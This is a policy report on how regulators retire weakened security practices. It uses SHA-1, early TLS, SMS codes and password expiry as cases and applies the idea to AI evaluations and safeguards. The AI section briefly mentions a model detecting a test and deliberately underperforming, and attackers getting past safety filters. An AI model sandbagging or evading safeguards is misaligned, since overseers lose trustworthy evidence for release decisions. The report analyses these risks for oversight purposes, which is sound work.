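# Retiring weak safety practices by regulation: when to mandate it, how to do it, and how it could apply to AI

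## What it means to retire a safety practice by rule

A safety practice is a control, test or safeguard that an organisation uses to prevent harm, or to show that it has done so. Practices weaken over time as attackers learn ways round them, computers get faster, and the systems they protect change. A regulator can respond by requiring a further check on top of the weakened practice, or by ordering organisations to stop using it. Two central banks recently took opposite approaches to the SMS code, a one-time password that a bank texts to a customer to confirm a payment.

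India's central bank let banks add payment checks without retiring SMS codes. In its directions on payment authentication, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) kept the country's rule that a domestic digital payment must pass at least two separate checks, with a few exemptions such as small contactless payments. Most of the industry was using an SMS code as one of the two. The directions let banks run more checks when a payment looks risky, for instance on the customer's location or usual habits. The central bank noted in its announcement, *RBI issues Directions on Framework on Authentication Mechanisms for Digital Payment Transactions* (2025), that the framework "does not call for discontinuation of SMS based OTP" (one-time password).

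The central bank of the United Arab Emirates gave licensed financial institutions until the end of March 2026 to eliminate one-time passwords sent by text message or email, as Khaleej Times reported in *No more OTPs* (2026). Banks moved their customers to approving payments inside an app. A bank that sends an SMS code after the deadline breaks the Emirati rule, whereas sending one meets part of a bank's duty under the Indian directions.

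### The mandate and the sunset clause

The Emirati order is a retirement mandate, which is a binding order that organisations stop using a named practice, or stop counting it towards compliance, by a set date. Advice doesn't qualify, however firm, because it isn't binding. The date usually gives organisations time to switch. In the Emirati case, Fintech News UAE quoted a circular under which the codes would "gradually be phased out" before the March deadline.

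Many weak practices do harm only because people rely on them. An order can end that reliance without forbidding the practice, by no longer letting it count towards compliance. For example, a company might still ask staff to change their passwords every month, but its auditor would give it no credit for doing so.

Like a retirement mandate, a sunset clause involves a date, but it ends a law, or part of one, on that date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose a statute requires banks to confirm large payments with an SMS code. If the statute lapses under a sunset clause, banks may keep using the code, switch to another method, or stop confirming payments altogether. Under a retirement mandate, banks must still confirm large payments, but an SMS code no longer satisfies that requirement.

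Repealing a rule does not by itself retire the practice. The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 directions repealed eight earlier circulars on card payments, the oldest from 2009, but still allow SMS codes.

### The ladder of status

Few practices go from approved to forbidden all at once. The clearest terms for the stages in between come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for federal agencies. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2019) defines four statuses. The examples below come from its tables and concern two ciphers. A cipher is a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. AES is the current standard, and Triple DES is an older cipher.

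| Status | What a user may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (NIST's word is "acceptable") | Use the practice as the guidance describes; no security risk is known | Encrypting with AES |
| Deprecated | Go on using it, but accept some risk | Encrypting with three-key Triple DES until the end of 2023 |
| Disallowed | Nothing new: the practice may no longer protect data | Encrypting with three-key Triple DES from 2024 |
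| Legacy use | Apply it only to material it already protects | Decrypting an old file that someone encrypted with Triple DES |

Every deprecated method in those 2019 tables is listed with the date on which it becomes disallowed, so firms know how long they have to stop using it. Deprecation can also restrict new users before existing ones. While Triple DES was deprecated, existing applications could keep encrypting with it, but new applications could not start doing so.

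Legacy use is allowed because people still need material that was protected under a retired practice. An agency that encrypted its archive with an old cipher, for example, still has to read the archive. This permission does not mean the data is still secure. In a draft revision of the same document, Barker and Roginsky (2024) propose stating explicitly that software should, by default, treat such data as no better assured than unprotected data. They reason that anyone who copied the encrypted file years ago can break it whether or not the owner ever opens it again. Restricting decryption would therefore gain little, so they recommend warning the user instead.

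NIST can also retire a whole class of methods at once by raising the minimum strength it requires. It measures strength in bits, and an attacker needs roughly 2^*n* steps to defeat a method with *n* bits of strength. Federal agencies needed at least 80 bits to protect data before 2014 and have needed at least 112 since then. The change multiplied the minimum work facing an attacker by 2^32, or about four billion, and retired every method that met the old minimum but not the new one, including the 80-bit cipher SKIPJACK.

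An agency can begin phasing out a practice before it fails. Much of today's encryption rests on public-key methods such as RSA, which let two computers set up a private connection without already sharing a secret. A powerful enough quantum computer could break these methods. Vought (2026) writes in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House memorandum to federal agencies, that no such machine is yet known to exist but that one may appear in the coming decade. NIST is acting on this forecast, and Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) set out how it will replace the vulnerable methods in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. EconoTimes's *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes a timetable with two stages, starting with deprecation.

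### Three practices, and what "weak" means for each

Three practices recur in the history of retirement mandates, and each can be weak in its own way.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. As NIST explains in announcing the retirement of the hash function SHA-1, even a slight change to the message alters the hash dramatically, so a recipient can use the hash to check that nobody has tampered with the text. Digital signatures depend on this because signing software signs the hash, not the document. The main danger is a collision, which is a pair of different messages with the same hash. An attacker who can make collisions can prepare a harmless contract and a harmful one that share a hash, get someone to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other. Collisions always exist because there are more possible messages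 than hashes, so security depends on how much computation it takes to find one. With a hash of *n* bits, blind trial finds a collision after about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, which for SHA-1's 160 bits is 2^80. A hash function is weak when someone finds a method that takes far less computation, or when computers become fast enough to make the blind search practical.

A hash function can hold several statuses at once because some of its uses do not depend on collisions. In the 2019 tables, SHA-1 is disallowed for making new signatures (with narrow exceptions), in legacy use for checking old ones, and acceptable where a collision would do no damage. NIST (2022) has since urged agencies to move off SHA-1 for every purpose. The 2024 draft still ties status to use, defining a disallowed method as one no longer allowed "for the stated purpose".

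Transport Layer Security, or TLS, protects data on its way between two computers, such as a shopper's browser and a shop's server. In an opening exchange, the computers agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms, the server proves its identity, and both sides work out a shared key. After that, an eavesdropper sees only scrambled data. Early versions of TLS, and its predecessor SSL, are weak because of design faults in the protocol. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* (2018), a guide for businesses that handle payment cards, states that there are "no known fixes" for these faults. Installing a newer version does not remove the danger if both sides still support an old one, because an attacker who can interfere with the opening exchange may be able to make them use it. The council therefore told businesses to upgrade and to disable any fallback to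 the old versions.

An SMS code is supposed to show that the person making a payment has the customer's phone, but it shows only that this person has obtained a message sent to the customer's number. A fraudster can do that without the phone by persuading the mobile carrier to move the number to a new SIM card (a SIM swap), or by setting up a fake bank page that asks the customer to type in the code. The Daily Tribune's *UAE Banks Phasing Out SMS, Email OTPs* lists both among the reasons for the Emirati change, along with interception of the message. An item of 30 September 2026 in NIST's *News & Updates* (2026) describes cheap, off-the-shelf equipment that can imitate a carrier's own and capture cellular traffic, so interception no longer requires a specialist's budget.

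"Weak" is a less precise term for SMS codes than for hash functions. Anyone can check a published collision, and it holds everywhere. An SMS code still stops a thief who has only a stolen password, and how often it fails depends on how careful the carriers are and how skilled the local fraudsters are. A regulator who calls SMS codes weak is judging fraud rates and the available alternatives.

### AI evaluations and safeguards

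The practices that AI developers use to manage risk are younger, and they come in two kinds.

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, to provide evidence for decisions about its release or use. To measure ability, testers might give the model hard virology questions, or a practice computer network to break into, and count its successes. Other evaluations measure tendencies, such as whether the model cheats on a task when cheating is easy.

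An AI safeguard limits the harm a model can do. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If the model acts on its own, the developer may add a monitor that flags suspicious actions to a person, or keep the model off the internet.

A developer combines the two when it argues that a model is fit for release. Suppose the concern is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer first tests the model for that ability. If the model does badly, the developer uses the results to argue that it could not give useful help. If the model does well, the developer must argue instead that the safeguards are strong enough, and it reports how often the filter caught such requests and how long hired attackers took to get past it.

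Either argument is only as strong as the practice it relies on. An evaluation is weak when its result no longer supports the conclusion the developer draws from it. A low score shows little if the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or if the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. A safeguard is weak when people can get past it easily and reliably.

For both kinds, a retirement mandate would probably take the "stop counting" form. Running an outdated test hurts nobody, and a leaky filter still stops some people, so a regulator would want to end only the developer's use of the test score or the filter as grounds for release.

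### Who can force a retirement

Four kinds of body can do it.

A regulator can use the law to fine a firm, withdraw its licence, or decide who pays when things go wrong. Under the Indian directions, a bank that lets a payment through without the required checks must compensate the customer for the whole loss. A similar rule could help enforce the retirement of a safety practice by making any firm that kept using it liable for the results. A regulator can only bind the firms under its authority, which usually excludes firms abroad.

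Standards bodies decide what counts as compliance. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security standard that card networks impose on merchants by contract, though it cannot fine anyone itself. When the council ruled that early TLS no longer counted as a security control, merchants who relied on it risked failing their next assessment. NIST has similar power through its testing programme for cryptographic modules, the components that do the encrypting inside a product. After 2030, if a validated module still includes SHA-1 as an approved algorithm, NIST will move it to a historical list.

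A large purchaser can help retire a weak practice by refusing to buy products that use it. According to NIST, the US government will not purchase modules that use SHA-1 after 2030. Under Vought's memorandum, agencies must require encryption that can withstand a quantum computer when they buy whole categories of product. The memorandum also gives them until 2 January 2030 to support TLS 1.3 or a successor. A purchaser's rule can also change what other customers are sold, because a vendor that has to rebuild a product for its biggest customer has little reason to maintain the old version for everyone else.

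NIST matters so much to companies it does not regulate because federal agencies buy from them. Its guidance on algorithms binds those agencies. Other organisations follow it by choice, though companies that want federal business have less choice. NIST (2026) accordingly presents its post-quantum report as a timeline for agencies and a planning resource for technology providers.

A gatekeeper is a private body that controls access to a market, such as a browser maker or a card network. If the maker of a popular browser stops it from connecting to sites that run an old version of TLS, the owners of those sites must upgrade or lose the visitors who use that browser. The browser maker needs no statute to do this, and its decision takes effect in every country where people use the browser. It also has no general duty to consult site owners first or to hear appeals from those who cannot upgrade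 in time.

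## Showing that a practice is weak enough to retire

Before ordering a practice out of use, a regulator needs evidence that it fails or soon will. For SHA-1, the public record of this evidence is unusually full. NIST specified SHA-1 in 1995, slightly modifying a 1993 function now known as SHA-0. Between 2005 and 2020, cryptographers found cheaper and cheaper ways to break it and published what the attacks cost, so readers can compare those costs with what the authorities were doing at the time.

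### The falling price of a collision

At a conference in August 2004, researchers announced breaks of several hash functions, including SHA-0 and the widely used MD5. They did not break SHA-1, and NIST (2004) published a comment on "the Continued Security Provided by SHA-1".

Six months later, Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) showed in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* that SHA-1 was weak too. Their method could find a collision in fewer than 2^69 operations, where one operation is roughly one computation of the hash. Blind trial takes 2^80, so their method was about 2,000 times faster. It still took too much computation for them to run in full, so they tested it on a version of SHA-1 that scrambles each block of a message in 58 steps instead of 80. They found real collisions in that version in 2^33 operations.

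Wang soon lowered the estimate to 2^63 operations, without publishing the details. NIST (2006) accepted the result but noted that nobody had yet confirmed it by producing a collision. NIST judged 2^63 operations "plainly within the realm of feasibility for a high-resource attacker".

Jesse Walker of Intel made an early estimate of what a SHA-1 collision would cost, which Schneier (2012) reprinted in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*. Walker assumed that an attack by the cryptographer Marc Stevens would need 2^60 operations, and used Amazon's server rental prices to estimate that a collision would cost about $2.77 million in 2012. If processing power kept doubling every 18 months while rental prices stayed flat, the cost would fall to about $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. In 2013, Stevens put his attack at 2^61 operations in *New collision attacks on SHA-1 based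 on optimal joint local-collision analysis*.

In 2015 Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, broke the core of the function in ten days on 64 graphics processors. Their attack let them choose the starting values, which SHA-1 normally fixes, so it could not be used for forgery. But they used their measurements to estimate that a real collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000, according to CIO's *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say*.

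*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented an actual collision, two PDF files that show different pictures but have the same hash. The work took the equivalent of 2^63.1 operations, spread over machines at Google. The paper estimates that renting Amazon machines for the second, more expensive phase would have cost an outsider $560,000 at list price, or $110,000 if they waited for cheap spare capacity.

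Three years later, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin cut the cost of a collision to $11,000 by using better mathematics and rented gaming hardware. They also carried out a more dangerous attack, the chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker chooses how both messages begin. They put its cost at $45,000 but paid $75,000, because rents were higher when they ran it and they wasted some time on preparation.

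| Year | Best public attack | Operations | Price of a collision | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Full SHA-1, on paper | 2^69 | – | NIST advises agencies to plan a move |
| 2006 | Improved estimate, unpublished | 2^63 | – | NIST tells agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010 |
| 2011 | No better published attack | – | – | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures |
| 2012–13 | Stevens's attack, on paper | 2^61 | $2.77 million (2012 estimate) | Federal ban on new signatures takes effect at the end of 2013 |
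| 2015 | Working break of the core function | 2^57.5 (core only) | $75,000–120,000 (projected) | A plan to extend the life of SHA-1 certificates fails |
| 2017 | First real collision | 2^63.1 | $110,000–560,000 (main phase) | Browsers reject SHA-1 certificates from January |
| 2020 | Cheaper collision; first chosen-prefix collision | 2^61.2; 2^63.4 | $11,000; $45,000 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | – | NIST sets the end of 2030 for all uses |

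The operation counts fall less smoothly than the prices, partly because researchers measured them on different chips. A count is the attack's running time divided by the time the same chip needs for one hash. Graphics processors speed up plain hashing more than they speed up the attack, so the same attack has a higher count on them. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that an attack needing 2^61 operations on an ordinary processor would need 2^64.7 on a graphics processor. Their own attack needs 2^61.2 on a graphics processor, which makes it about eleven times faster.

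For a regulator, money is the better measure because it reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods. Walker's forecast was too high. He had expected this because he counted only ordinary servers and assumed no further progress in cryptanalysis.

### How far official action lagged

NIST reacted to the 2005 attack within days, but mildly. William Burr, who managed its security technology group, told agencies to start planning and added that "There's really no emergency here" (Nextgov, *Hashing out encryption*, 2005). NIST had already planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because computers were getting faster, according to Route Fifty's *NIST says agencies should begin move to stronger hashing tools* (2006). In March 2006, thirteen months after the attack, NIST told agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and to use SHA-2, a family of stronger hash functions, after 2010.

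NIST then postponed the deadline for giving up SHA-1 signatures. Its revised guidance of January 2011 made the end of 2010 a recommended date and the end of 2013 the binding date for federal agencies, according to *Security Considerations for the SHA-0 and SHA-1 Message-Digest Algorithms* (Polk, Chen and colleagues, 2011), an advisory for designers of internet protocols.

The web took longer to retire SHA-1. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site by signing its key. Certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, which decided in October 2014 to phase out SHA-1. Certificate authorities had to stop issuing new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and most browsers stopped accepting them from January 2017. CIO reported that the falling cost of the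 attack determined the January date.

In October 2015 the forum was voting on a proposal to loosen its own rule by letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. Stevens and colleagues published their $75,000 estimate during the vote and urged members to reject the extension, and the proposal's sponsors withdrew it. In their 2017 paper, Stevens and colleagues credit the new cost figures with an "almost immediate effect". This is their own account of their influence, but it is plausible. The forum's members could have read about a 2^61 attack two years earlier, but in 2015 they also had a working computation and a price that many criminals could pay.

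How late these changes came depends on the starting date. Federal agencies had almost nine years from February 2005 before they had to stop signing with SHA-1. Browser makers took almost twelve years to refuse SHA-1 certificates, and NIST's date for ending every use is almost twenty-six years after that February. If we count from the first public collision instead, the federal ban came at least three years early and browser makers acted in the same year. The second count is too favorable to the authorities, because it assumes that nobody could make a collision in secret before someone did it in public.

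In December 2022, nearly three years after Leurent and Peyrin's attack, NIST announced that it would end all remaining use of SHA-1 for protecting data by 31 December 2030. The specification will stay available after that date for legacy use. The federal standard for hash functions, FIPS 180-4, still includes SHA-1. NIST plans to replace it with FIPS 180-5, which will omit SHA-1, but the new version does not appear to have come out. NIST (2023) announced the decision to revise the standard in March of that year and said that work on the revision had not begun. NIST still listed the new standard among its plans when it updated its press release on SHA-1 in April 2026.

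### Why signatures failed first

NIST treated SHA-1 as broken only for some uses. In April 2006 it said that the attack mainly threatened arrangements in which one party prepares a message, a second party signs it, and others rely on the signature, as with certificates and timestamps.

A collision does not help a forger who has to match an existing message. Suppose two firms signed a contract in 2003 and someone now wants to move their signatures to a different text. The forger did not choose the original wording and must find a second text with the same hash. By blind trial this takes about 2^160 attempts, compared with 2^80 to find a collision. Polk and colleagues knew of no such attack specific to the full SHA-1. The best published attempt to work back from a hash to a message covered only 48 of the 80 steps and needed 2^159 operations. Agencies could therefore keep checking old SHA-1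 signatures after they had stopped making new ones.

Another use of SHA-1 resists collision attacks for a different reason. In HMAC, two computers that share a secret mix it into the hash of each message, which proves to the recipient that the message came from someone who knows the secret. Someone searching for collisions can normally compute billions of hashes alone, but an attacker who lacks the HMAC secret has to collect hashes from someone who has it, which is far slower. NIST's 2015 policy still allowed SHA-1 for HMAC, key derivation and random number generation. Leurent and Peyrin describe HMAC with SHA-1 as relatively safe.

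Some signatures became forgeable before others. The 2017 collision required both files to begin identically and gave the researchers little control over the bytes that differed, so they exploited a quirk of the image format to produce two different pictures. A chosen-prefix collision lets the files begin differently, but for years it required much more computation. Stevens estimated in 2013 that it would take 2^77.1 operations. By 2020 it took 2^63.4, about 13,000 times fewer.

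Leurent and Peyrin applied their SHA-1 attack to PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email in which users vouch for each other's keys. They made two keys whose identity certificates had the same SHA-1 hash. The first key carried the victim's name, and the second carried the attacker's name and photograph. An attacker could show the second key to people who can confirm that the name and photograph are genuine, and have them sign it. Because the hashes match, the attacker could then copy those signatures to the first key and sign documents as the victim.

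Even then, some signatures could not be forged in practice. When two computers open a TLS connection, they may use SHA-1 to sign a record of their opening exchange. A forger has to produce the chosen-prefix collision while they wait, usually within seconds, but the 2020 computation took two months. Money was no longer the obstacle, since Leurent and Peyrin estimate that defeating the combination of MD5 and SHA-1 used in TLS 1.0 and 1.1 would cost $720,000.

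A claim that a practice is weak is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a use. For sixteen years NIST followed this principle in its SHA-1 policy, ruling out SHA-1 for signatures and allowing its other uses. Leurent and Peyrin argue for removing SHA-1 everywhere, even where nobody has shown that its flaws matter. As with old versions of TLS, an attacker may be able to force two computers back to SHA-1 if both still support it. Exempting a safe use can therefore keep the practice available for an unsafe one.

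NIST's 2022 plan also covers every use of SHA-1. The agency explained that attacks on SHA-1 in "other applications" had grown increasingly severe, and cited Leurent and Peyrin. Their paper only partly supports this, because the attack they carried out was on signatures and they found HMAC relatively safe. The 2030 date is better justified by the danger that systems could be forced to fall back to SHA-1 and by the existence of good replacements.

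### What the certificate cutoff left in place

SHA-1 certificates stayed in circulation after the cutoff, mainly because some owners could not upgrade their equipment. The forum's rules applied only to authorities' master certificates that were actively enrolled in the scheme. An authority could withdraw a master certificate from the scheme and keep using it to sign SHA-1 certificates for customers with old devices. Those devices still trusted it because nobody had updated their lists of trusted certificates. Stevens and colleagues report that authorities did this, and that the internet company Cloudflare was still selling SHA-1 certificates in 2017. The rules also did not cover certificates for uses other than websites, such as those in up to 10 percent of credit card payment systems.

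There is a reasonable case for such exceptions. An old payment terminal that accepts only SHA-1 stops working if its operator can't get a SHA-1 certificate, and refusing to issue one doesn't make the terminal safer. But newer software accepted these certificates too. Leurent and Peyrin found that the mail program in Windows 10 seemed to open a connection secured by a SHA-1 certificate without warning. They also pointed out that if an authority still issued these certificates with predictable serial numbers, an attacker might be able to forge a certificate authority, as researchers had done with MD5 in 2008.

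The cutoff did not apply outside the web. Around the start of 2020, roughly 17 percent of servers running SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, still used SHA-1 to sign their opening exchange, and 18 percent of top-level internet domains still used it to sign their address records.

### Acting before anyone has demonstrated a failure

In 2006 NIST set a deadline for moving from SHA-1 to SHA-2 because of a theoretical argument that SHA-1 was weak. Nobody produced a SHA-1 collision, two different inputs with the same hash, until 2017. A regulator that had waited for one would have started the move only then, when producing a collision already cost little more than a house.

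Secret attacks are another reason not to wait. In May 2012 investigators found Flame, espionage software that had been infecting computers in the Middle East. Its makers had disguised it as a Windows update by forging a signature with a chosen-prefix attack on MD5. The attack was secret until researchers discovered it by analysing the forgery. An attack may therefore have been possible before its first public demonstration.

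Theoretical claims can also be wrong, as several about SHA-1 were. In June 2009, McDonald, Hawkes and Pieprzyk (2009) announced an attack in *Differential Path for SHA-1 with complexity* that needed only 2^52 operations. That would have been 2,000 times fewer than Wang's improved attack needed, and within reach of almost anybody. They withdrew the paper ten weeks later because it relied on an incorrect estimate from another researcher, Stéphane Manuel, of the number of operations required. Manuel had himself claimed an attack at 2^51, but that claim is missing from the published version of his paper. Stevens later checked a third claim, of 2^58, and concluded that the attack might need about eleven times as many operations as claimed.

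These errors all concerned how badly SHA-1 was broken. Wang's finding that collisions took far less work than they should have was sound, and so was the decision to stop using SHA-1. A regulator who believed the 2^52 figure would have mistimed the ban, perhaps by bringing it forward to 2009, when most systems could not yet do without SHA-1. As late as 2011, Polk and colleagues advised against strictly prohibiting SHA-1 signatures because they were in use "nearly everywhere".

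That suggests different steps should require different evidence. A sound argument that experts have examined is enough to justify planning a move and barring the practice from new systems. These steps do little harm if the argument turns out to be wrong, and in SHA-1's case faster computers would have forced the move anyway. An emergency ban or a suddenly shortened deadline can break working systems, so it should require evidence that others have reproduced.

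Other researchers can check a claimed attack without carrying it out in full. One had partly verified Wang's 2^63 estimate for SHA-1 by 2007. In 2013 Stevens released working code for the central part of his attack, so anyone could run it and measure its speed. Attacks on reduced versions of a function are weaker evidence because, as Polk and colleagues explain, the number of steps an attack can reach does not show how close the full function is to being broken. Cryptographers had found collisions for 75 of SHA-1's 80 steps by 2011, but the first collision for the full function came six years later.

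### Four questions to ask of any practice

1. Has anyone demonstrated the failure, or only argued for it? If it is only an argument, the regulator should find out who has checked it and what they were able to run, and can pay for a test if nobody has. For some practices demonstrations are plentiful. Fraudsters have shown many times that they can get hold of SMS codes, and what remains uncertain is how often they succeed.

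2. For which use does it fail? The order should name that use. Before exempting the others, the regulator should check whether an attacker could exploit the exemption to bring the practice back where it is unsafe.

3. Is the failure getting cheaper to exploit? A single price says little about how long it is safe to wait, so the regulator needs at least two, some years apart, worked out for the cheapest equipment an attacker could use. It also matters how many victims the attacker can reach for the money. Leurent and Peyrin note that one chosen-prefix collision can serve against many PGP users. At $45,000 for the computation, a thousand victims would cost $45 each.

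4. Is a working substitute available? NIST had published the main SHA-2 functions in 2002, but in 2006 most deployed systems still could not use them. A bank that signed with SHA-2 would have produced signatures that many of its customers' computers could not check. A substitute works only once the people at the other end can use it too. It should also be unlikely to fail in the same way as the practice it replaces. SHA-2 has a similar design to SHA-1, so NIST planned a public competition for a further hash function while SHA-2 was still sound, and published the result, SHA-3, in 2015.

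## Choosing between retiring the practice, adding a requirement and waiting

A regulator that has shown a practice to be weak can order firms to stop using it, require a stronger practice as well, or wait for firms to drop the weak one on their own. Adding a requirement achieves little if people can keep using the old practice instead of the new one, though it looks cautious because it takes nothing away.

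### Layers and alternatives

A safety practice can be a layer, which is required in addition to others, or an alternative, which people may use instead of others. An attacker has to defeat every layer but can pick the easiest alternative. Similarly, if a regulator accepts any one of several tests, a firm seeking approval will tend to submit the one it finds easiest to pass.

Suppose a weak control lets through a share *a* of attacks and a strong control lets through a smaller share *b*. If attackers must get past both controls, and the controls fail independently, the share that succeeds is *a* × *b*. If getting past either one is enough, attackers target the weak one and the share is *a*. If the regulator retires the weak control, the share is *b*. The table below uses *a* = 0.24, the rate at which determined attackers got past SMS codes in a study at Google, and an illustrative *b* of 0.01.

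| Arrangement | Share let through | Successes per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both controls required (layers) | 0.0024 | 24 |
| Strong control only (weak one retired) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Either control accepted (alternatives) | 0.24 | 2,400 |

Retiring the weak control cuts successful attacks from 2,400 to 100 if it was an alternative to the stronger control, but raises them from 24 to 100 if it was a layer used together with the stronger control.

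The figure for alternatives is slightly too low if an attacker stopped by one control can try the other. The attack then succeeds when either control fails, which happens 24.76 percent of the time if the failures are independent.

One practice can be both a layer and an alternative. When a bank asks for a password and then texts a code, the code is a layer on top of the password. If customers can give approval in an app instead of entering the code, the code is also an alternative to the app. And if a customer can reset a forgotten password with only a texted code, the code is an alternative to the password too. To find out which applies, a regulator can list every route into an account, including the recovery routes, and note the minimum checks each one requires.

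NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three levels of login security, and the upper two show the difference between adding a requirement and retiring a practice. At the middle level, a service must offer at least one login method that resists phishing, but customers may still use a password and a texted code, and those who do are no safer than before. At the top level, every login must resist phishing, which rules out texted codes. NIST also tells federal agencies to require their own staff and contractors to use phishing-resistant methods, so an attacker cannot target a weaker one.

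### When controls fail together

Multiplying *a* by *b* assumes that an attack that beats one control is no more likely than other attacks to beat the second, but the same trick often defeats both. For example, a fake bank page can collect the password and then the SMS code, passing each to the real site as the customer types it.

To allow for this, let *q* be the share of attacks beating the strong control that would also beat the weak one. The two layers together let through *b* × *q*. If the controls fail independently, *q* is 0.24 and the result is 0.0024, as before. If *q* is 0.5, the result is 0.005. If *q* is 1, the result is 0.01 and the weak layer stops no additional attacks. *q* can also be lower than 0.24 if the two controls fail against different kinds of attacker, in which case the weak layer stops more attacks than it would if the failures were independent.

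A regulator should ask for *q* rather than a correlation coefficient. When the controls' failure rates are as far apart as 0.24 and 0.01, complete overlap produces a coefficient of only about 0.18, which most readers would take to mean that the controls are nearly independent.

### What SMS codes stopped at Google

The 0.24 comes from *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019). Google asks for extra proof of identity when a sign-in looks risky, such as one from a new country. The researchers identified more than 350,000 hijacking attempts from spring 2018 and looked up which check each hijacker faced and whether the hijacker passed. They distinguished between bots trying stolen passwords, phishers working in bulk, and attackers targeting particular people.

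| Check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by SMS | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Question about the last login location | 100% | 10% | – |

If Google had asked only for a password, hijackers who had the right one would have got in. The SMS code stopped about three quarters of the most determined hijackers and almost all the others. Few customers face the most determined kind. In *New research* (2019), a blog post about the study, Google estimated that one user in a million faces the hackers for hire who break into a chosen account for about $750. For everyone else, the code's 4 percent failure rate against bulk phishing is a better guide than its 24 percent failure rate against the most determined hijackers.

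These figures have several weaknesses. The targeted sample was small, with 453 checks on 214 accounts, so the failure rate for SMS codes could be from 18 to 30 percent. The researchers did not assign checks at random, and people who had set up phone prompts may have been more careful in other ways. They also counted a check as successful whenever the hijacker did not pass it, even if the hijacker skipped it and tried another, as 38 percent of phishers facing an SMS code did. Google's defences together kept out 92 percent of phishing attacks, less than the 96 percent for the SMS code alone.

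The table also shows that *b* depends on the attacker. Phone prompts let through 1 percent of bulk phishing but 10 percent of targeted attacks. Replacing SMS codes with prompts would cut the failure rate against targeted attackers from 24 percent to 10 percent. Security keys, small devices that respond only to the genuine site, might do better. Both targeted attacks on accounts with keys failed, but the sample included only those two.

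A later Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), found a smaller gap between SMS codes and the alternatives. The team examined 7,861 workplace accounts where attackers had tried a leaked password and met a second check. SMS codes failed 1.66 percent of the time and Microsoft's authenticator app about 1 percent. The team did not separate targeted attackers from the rest, so its result does not contradict Google's 24 percent. Across all workplace accounts, the team estimated that attackers broke into 0.0079 percent of those with a second check and 1.0071 percent of those without.

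Both studies suggest that a weak second check is far better than none. Where the SMS code is one of two compulsory checks, as at most Indian banks, dropping it without a replacement would let in the thieves it now stops. The case for the Emirati approach is strongest where customers can already approve payments in an app, because a ban then removes the easier route.

### When even a layer should go

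If we count only the attacks stopped, a weak layer is worth keeping if it stops any attack that beats the strong control. There are still three reasons to remove a weak layer, which are that it causes harm, gives false assurance, or uses up effort that better controls need. Rules that make everyone change their password every month or quarter are a good test of all three.

The rule that passwords must be changed regularly dates from a time when cracking one took months, so a monthly change could replace a password before an attacker cracked it. The rule was also meant to lock out undetected intruders. Used this way, it adds a layer of protection, because a thief who has the old password must also work out the new one.

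Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested how hard it is to guess a new password from an old one. The University of North Carolina made its staff and students change their passwords every three months, and gave the researchers scrambled passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts. The researchers cracked as many as they could, which left 7,752 accounts with at least one known password and a later one to guess. They wrote a program that tried small changes to the old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". They used four fifths of the accounts to work out which changes the program should try first, and tested it on the rest.

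An attacker who could test guesses without limit, as with a stolen encrypted file, would find the later password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker guessing at a login page, which may lock after a few errors, would succeed for 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. Where a user had altered an old password in this way before, the success rate for unlimited guessing rose from 41 to 63 percent. Strong passwords offered surprisingly little protection. The program did best against the accounts with the weakest passwords, but it broke about 40 percent of those with the strongest and only 22 percent of a group near the bottom in password strength. The researchers suggest that people who have put effort into inventing a good password are reluctant to do it again.

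The 41 percent figure may be too high for passwords in general, because the sample left out people whose passwords nobody could crack. But the program tried only a limited set of changes, and a better program would find more.

This is good evidence that the practice gives false assurance. A manager who counts on the quarterly password change to shut out an intruder would be wrong for two accounts in five if the intruder can guess freely. Even a change that works comes too late if the intruder does all the damage on the first day.

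The evidence that the rule causes harm is weaker. Earlier surveys reported that people who must keep changing their passwords write them down or choose very simple ones. Zhang and colleagues could not check whether forced changes lead to simpler passwords because they had no comparable system without them. Suppose half of all password thieves finish before the next change, and the other half find the new password 41 percent of the time. The rule would then defeat about 30 percent of thefts, and it would do more harm than good only if simpler passwords increased the number of thefts by more than about 42 percent.

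As for effort, the researchers suggested that organisations could give up forced password changes, perhaps as a concession to users, and ask for much longer passwords in return. Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), in *Revisiting Password Rules*, extended the criticism to other familiar advice, such as never writing a password down, which they traced to the security concerns of an earlier period.

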